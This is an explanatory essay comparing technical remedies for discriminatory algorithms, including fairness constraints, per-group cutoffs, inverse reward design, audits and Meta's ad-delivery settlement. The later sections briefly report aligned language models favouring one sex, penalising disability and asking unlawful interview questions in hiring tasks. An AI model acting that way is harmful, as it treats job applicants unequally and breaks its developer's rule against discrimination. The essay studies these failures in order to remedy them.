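Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2024) built *FairTargetSim*, a simulator that lets people try out definitions of a good employee. The user sets sliders for the importance of memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and restraint. The program ranks real people by the weighted average of their cognitive test results, labels 100 from the top 15 percent as good employees, and trains a model to find others like them. The user then repeats this with different weights and compares whom the two models select. Gala and colleagues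 report that the two groups often differ greatly by sex, age, education or nationality. The simulator can show that the definition matters, but it can't show which definition is right because it has no data on job performance.

One suggestion for real hiring tools is to combine several managers' judgments, or to use measures such as sales, length of stay and years to promotion. These records can also be biased. If managers promote women more slowly than equally good men, a model trained on years to promotion will underrate women.

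### Limiting the gap in error rates

A fairness constraint leaves the target alone and restricts which models training may choose. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, study a common version. Added to the lender's original training objective, it reads:

minimize (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

subject to |P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = *b*, *Y* = *y*)| ≤ *r*

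for every pair of groups *a* and *b*, and for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. Here *Ŷ* is the model's decision, *S* is the person's group, and *Y* is the recorded outcome.

For a recidivism score, *Ŷ* = 1 means the tool flags someone, and *Y* = 1 means police rearrest them. Setting *y* to 0 compares false positive rates, and setting it to 1 compares the shares of rearrested people whom the tool flagged. The bound *r* is the largest gap allowed in either comparison, ranging from 0, which requires equal rates, to 1, which allows any gap.

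In Broward County, the gap between Black and white defendants was 21.4 percentage points in the first comparison and 19.7 points in the second. COMPAS therefore meets the constraint only if *r* is at least 0.214. If *r* were 0.05, the developer would have to find a model with both gaps no larger than 5 points, even if that model made more errors overall.

A constraint can reduce learning errors that fall mainly on one group and disparities that the operator would otherwise tolerate. The operator has to choose *r*, decide which errors matter, and know which group each person in the training data belongs to. But the constraint can't correct a bad label, because *Y* is whatever the records contain. A tool that perfectly predicts arrests satisfies a bound of 0, however unevenly the police make those arrests.

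### Predicting first and adjusting afterwards

A developer can train the most accurate model possible and then choose a separate cutoff for each group, instead of constraining training. Suppose that among applicants who would repay, 80 percent of men and 65 percent of women score above 70. If 80 percent of these women score above 60, lowering the women's cutoff from 70 to 60 removes the 15-percentage-point gap in approval rates. The lender would still have to check the gap among applicants who would not repay.

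Researchers had widely assumed that this simple method was worse than building fairness into the data or the training. Cruz and Hardt tested the assumption by training 11,000 models, mostly on US census survey data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. They combined standard learning methods with five fairness methods, then took the model with the most accurate scores in each task and adjusted its cutoffs for different values of *r*. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others.

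Earlier comparisons were misleading partly because the methods started from scores of different quality. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, but its advantage came from those better scores, to which adjusted cutoffs could then be applied. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for the result. If a model's scores match each person's true probability, the most accurate fair rule under many fairness criteria is a cutoff for each group, sometimes with a random draw for people exactly at the cutoff.

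A related experiment concerns how harmful different errors are, rather than fairness. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience, so developers often give missed cases more weight in the loss function. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on neural networks that looked for disease in chest X-rays. It also tested the practice on transformers, a newer type of neural network, that sorted small photographs from CIFAR, a standard image collection.

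The researchers gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of the others. They trained some models with those weights and others without them, then adjusted the second group's predictions for the same weights. They scored both groups by the weighted loss, which only the first group had trained to minimize. The table gives averages over five runs, and lower losses are better.

| Class given extra weight | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
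|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Photographs of cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Photographs of maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Adjusting afterwards worked best every time, but its effect on final decisions was smaller. By the researchers' measure of a decision's value, it improved pneumonia decisions by about 6 percent but made no difference on average for enlarged hearts or infiltration.

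Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two jobs that a classifier does. It has to learn how likely each patient is to have pneumonia, and it has to choose what to report given the costs. If the true probability is *q*, the report that minimizes the weighted loss is

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*).

When training weights errors by their severity, the model reports a 92 percent chance of pneumonia for a patient whose actual chance is 10 percent, and 99 percent for a patient whose actual chance is 50 percent. These reports are suitably cautious, but they are so close together that the model gets little reward for learning to tell the two patients apart. Ordinary training rewards that distinction more, and the formula can add the caution afterward. Severity still has to be accounted for either during or after training, since models trained without the weights and never adjusted did worse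 than models trained with them.

Autor and colleagues did not test fairness constraints, though they note the resemblance to research on fairness. A constraint could weaken learning in a similar way, because a model can satisfy it by predicting less accurately for the group whose outcomes are easier to predict. Together with the results from Cruz and Hardt, this suggests that a developer should normally get the best predictions first and then impose fairness on the decisions. Both sets of experiments involved classification, so we can learn little from them about how to train a language model that writes its own answers.

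The two adjustments also differ legally. A hospital can apply the same cost formula to every patient, but separate cutoffs require an operator to use each applicant's race or sex in the decision, which US law would often treat as disparate treatment. With constrained training, a lender can use race while building the model and leave it out of the finished one, so it may have good reason to accept the method's lower accuracy. Some lenders may find even this too legally risky. According to Black and colleagues, Upstart's monitor set aside standard fairness methods, apparently for legal reasons, and instead built models from different subsets of the input variables and compared their results by race.

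### Treating the objective as a clue

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses specification errors in a different way. The system treats its written objective as evidence about what its designers wanted, and not as the goal itself. It considers several possible goals and weighs each by

P(goal | objective) ∝ P(objective | goal, training cases) × P(goal).

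The middle term is the chance that designers with that goal would have written this objective, given the cases they had in mind.

Suppose the car lender's staff chose the late-payment label while thinking about borrowers outside the district, where people who pay late usually fail to repay. They would have chosen that label whether they cared about punctuality or repayment, so each goal keeps a probability of one half. In the district, the two goals lead to different decisions, because lending to a typical applicant there is worth $600 to a lender that cares about repayment and −$200 to one that cares about punctuality.

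| What the system does | Worth if the goal is repayment | Worth if the goal is punctuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lends | $600 | −$200 | $200 |
| Asks the lender first, at a cost of $20 | $580 | −$20 | $280 |

In an assistance game, the system's only aim is to satisfy a person's goal, which the person knows and the system doesn't. The system therefore does better by asking questions, watching what the person does and accepting correction.

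Either method could have exposed the late-payment mistake before the lender refused anyone. But someone would have had to include repayment in full among the possible goals and supply data on it. The lender would also have had to answer the question, and an operator that avoids counting refusals by race may avoid this question too. Neither method would help in the version where the lender had only 20 loans from the district, because there the goal was clear but the data were thin. "Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated navigation tasks, so the method's value for lending is a conjecture.

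### Learning from people's choices

Developers of language models train them on people's preferences between answers, and a lender could do something similar by asking loan officers which of two applicants deserves a loan. A standard model assigns each applicant a score *s* so that

P(*A* chosen over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*)))).

If officers choose a man over an identical woman 60 times in 100, the man's fitted score will be about 0.41 higher. A system that always picks the higher score will then choose the man all 100 times. Fitting scores to human choices in this way would have made things worse at Earnest, which allegedly built a model to copy its underwriters' decisions.

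Preferences are more useful when people compare whole policies. Someone could show a lender's managers two models, one of which lends more to a disadvantaged group but costs more, and ask which they would use. Their answer would supply a limit that nobody had written down. Because the answer comes from the managers, this method can correct a specification that misstates what the lender wants, but it can't resolve a conflict between the lender and its applicants.

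### Asking the people affected

Kasy wants randomly chosen citizens to debate the objectives of automated systems. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes a more limited change, in which platforms ask users which ads for economic opportunities they want to see instead of relying on estimates of what is relevant to them. A woman who wants to see ads for engineering jobs could then say so, whatever people like her have clicked on before.

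In Broward County, a panel that included people who had been through the courts could have decided how to weigh jailing someone who would not be rearrested against releasing someone who would be. If the panel had judged the first error three times as bad as the second, jail would be justified only when a defendant's chance of rearrest, *p*, is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which means above 75 percent. Only 61 percent of the defendants COMPAS flagged were rearrested, so by this standard a judge should have released the average flagged defendant.

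A panel can choose between incompatible fairness measures before anyone is jailed, though it can't reconcile them. It can also address the conflict between an operator and the people it judges, which the other techniques mostly don't address. That requires the panel's decision to bind the operator, because a county could otherwise hear the panel's advice and keep its old cutoff.

### Auditing before deployment

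An audit runs the system on test cases and compares the results by group. It doesn't correct the system, but an operator who sees the results before launch will know about any disparities it found.

Smaller biases take more tests to detect. Two applications that differed only in birth date were enough to reveal iTutorGroup's alleged rule. Aligned language models choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100, and an auditor would need roughly 2,200 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting the smaller disability penalty would take about 7,200. A developer can easily run that many tests, but an employer can't detect such a preference from 20 hires a year.

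An audit also goes out of date when the model changes. Earnest's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office requires extra testing after specified events, which may include a model update or a credible employee complaint. It also requires a way for staff to report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions, which might have helped, since Earnest's underwriters were already discussing one another's biases.

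### The techniques applied to the cases

The confidence column is a judgment of how likely the remedy would have been to prevent the harm. The Earnest and iTutorGroup rows assume the allegations are true.

| Case | Gap diagnosed | Technique that could have helped | Condition for it to work | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest's green card rule | Faithful execution, or a specification error if Earnest cared only about collecting its loans | Audit of the written rules, followed by an individual estimate of collection risk | Earnest had no wish to exclude these applicants | Low |
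| Earnest's college default rates | Unresolved | Audit of whether the rate predicted applicants' own defaults, and whom it penalized | Enough repayment history, and willingness to drop the input | Medium |
| Earnest's copying of underwriters | Specification error | Repayment as the target | Enough older loans with known outcomes | Medium |
| COMPAS | Faithful execution for the unequal error rates; specification error for the arrest label if courts want to prevent crime | A panel of affected people to weigh the errors, then a cutoff based on its decision | The panel's decision binds the court | Low |
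| iTutorGroup | Harmful objective | Enforcement of age discrimination law | Someone detects the rule | High, once detected |
| Amazon's résumé scorer | Specification error combined with learning errors | Job performance as the target, and an audit | Reliable performance records for enough women | Low for a fair tool, high for stopping a bad one |
| Job-ad delivery | Specification error for the advertiser; tolerated disparity for the platform | A limit on the difference in delivery | The limit is strict and binding for job ads | Medium |
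| Aligned language models | Specification or learning error, where the developer has a rule against favoritism | Editing the model's internal state for race and sex; more training examples about disability | The developer makes the change and retests | Medium for race and sex, low for disability |

COMPAS is the hardest case to settle. Changing the cutoff would not fix the use of arrests as the label, and courts have no complete record of crime to use instead. If the panel wanted equal error rates instead of fewer detentions, the county would probably need different cutoffs by race and face a constitutional challenge. The overstated scores for women would have been much easier to prevent, because an audit by sex would have revealed them and the county could have switched to the vendor's test for women.

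In Amazon's case, auditing achieved most of what it can, because the company found the bias, tried to fix it and abandoned the project. Building a fair tool would have been much harder. In the hypothetical company where 900 men and 100 women applied and 10 percent of each were hired, only 10 women would have performance records, which is too few to learn much from. The company also would not know how the women it rejected would have performed.

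Meta, which owns Facebook, has tested the limit on ad delivery in practice. In 2022 it settled a federal case over discrimination in housing ads and agreed to build a system that adjusts bids when an ad reaches too few people of one sex or race. The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ads shown to the people that ad could reach. If women get 50 percent of all those ads but 60 percent of this ad's views, the difference is 10 percentage points. The settlement requires a difference of at most 10 points for most housing ads and at most 5 points for a smaller proportion. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

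In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. They turned the system on by labeling ads for products such as golf or hair products as housing ads. In all 18 tests on race, the difference was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it. But when they labeled a hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, the difference stayed above 10 points. That test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests the system did much less where no settlement required it.

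The skew that Lambrecht and Tucker found might have passed the test anyway. If men see an ad 20 percent more often than women, they get about 54.5 percent of the views. That is 4.5 points from an even split, which is below even the stricter limit. A limit would have to be tighter to prevent that skew.

Meta's system also raised the cost of reaching each person by an average of 12 percent and reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues found that dividing an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so Meta's design caused the losses, not the goal of equal delivery.

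A developer's correction to a language model would reach every employer that uses it. Wang and colleagues contrast this with human discrimination, where a minority of employers are responsible and regulators can in principle tackle them one firm at a time. The internal edit that Karvonen and Marks tested worked well for race and sex, but nobody has yet shown that more training examples would remove the disability penalty. Equal treatment may also be the wrong standard for disability. Wang and colleagues note that US disability law requires reasonable accommodation, so a model could treat identical résumés the same way and still mishandle an applicant who needs a different kind of interview.

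### When the operator wants the discriminatory result

Every technique that makes a model follow its operator's wishes more closely will serve a prejudiced operator better. Suppose the car lender's owner wants no Black customers and has told staff to refuse applicants from one postal code. Of 500 Black applicants, 300 live there, as do 50 white applicants. The rule is a poor proxy for what the owner wants, because it refuses the 50 white applicants and lets 200 Black applicants through.

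| | The written rule | A system that correctly infers the owner's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused for their race or address | 300 | 500 |
| White applicants refused for their address | 50 | 0 |

If an owner uses postal codes to exclude Black applicants, a more accurate objective would target race itself, or whatever predicts it best. Inverse reward design would treat the postal code as evidence of what the owner wants, and an honest answer from the owner would settle the question. A model trained on the owner's choices between applicants would learn the same preference, and the owner could use an audit to find out which Black applicants had been approved. Even a fairness constraint would work only if the owner left it on.

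A constraint that the operator can't remove helps here, and one source of it is the developer. OpenAI ranks its rule against discrimination above anything an employer writes, so a model that followed the rule would refuse the owner's order, however clear it was. Models don't yet do this reliably, as their unlawful interview questions showed. The rule also doesn't constrain an operator that writes its own software, as iTutorGroup allegedly did, or one that downloads an open-weight model and trains the rule out of it.

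The law applies to all of these operators, but it works only if someone detects the discrimination, and it covers only what legislators and courts have prohibited. It can change the behavior of operators that merely tolerate a disparity. A lender that keeps a worse model to save $60,000 a year will switch if it expects keeping the model to cost more than that. Fines may be too small to change a large company's behavior. Meta's civil penalty in the housing case was $115,054, the maximum under the housing law at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta's duty to change its system mattered more, and a court was to oversee it through June 27, 2026, according to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

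Whoever writes an outside constraint then has the lender's original problem, because the rule is a proxy for what they wanted and an unwilling operator will look for the easiest way to satisfy it. Imana and colleagues identify several such loopholes in Meta's settlement. The settlement counts views rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives all ads equal weight regardless of size. For race, 19 percent of larger housing ads may exceed the 10-point limit. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views, so a platform could meet its target while leaving most of what people see unchanged.

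Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta exploited either loophole, but if it did, the outside reviewer who checks compliance would have trouble noticing, because Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the figures. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people each ad reaches, setting separate targets for large and small advertisers, and having reviewers run their own test ads.
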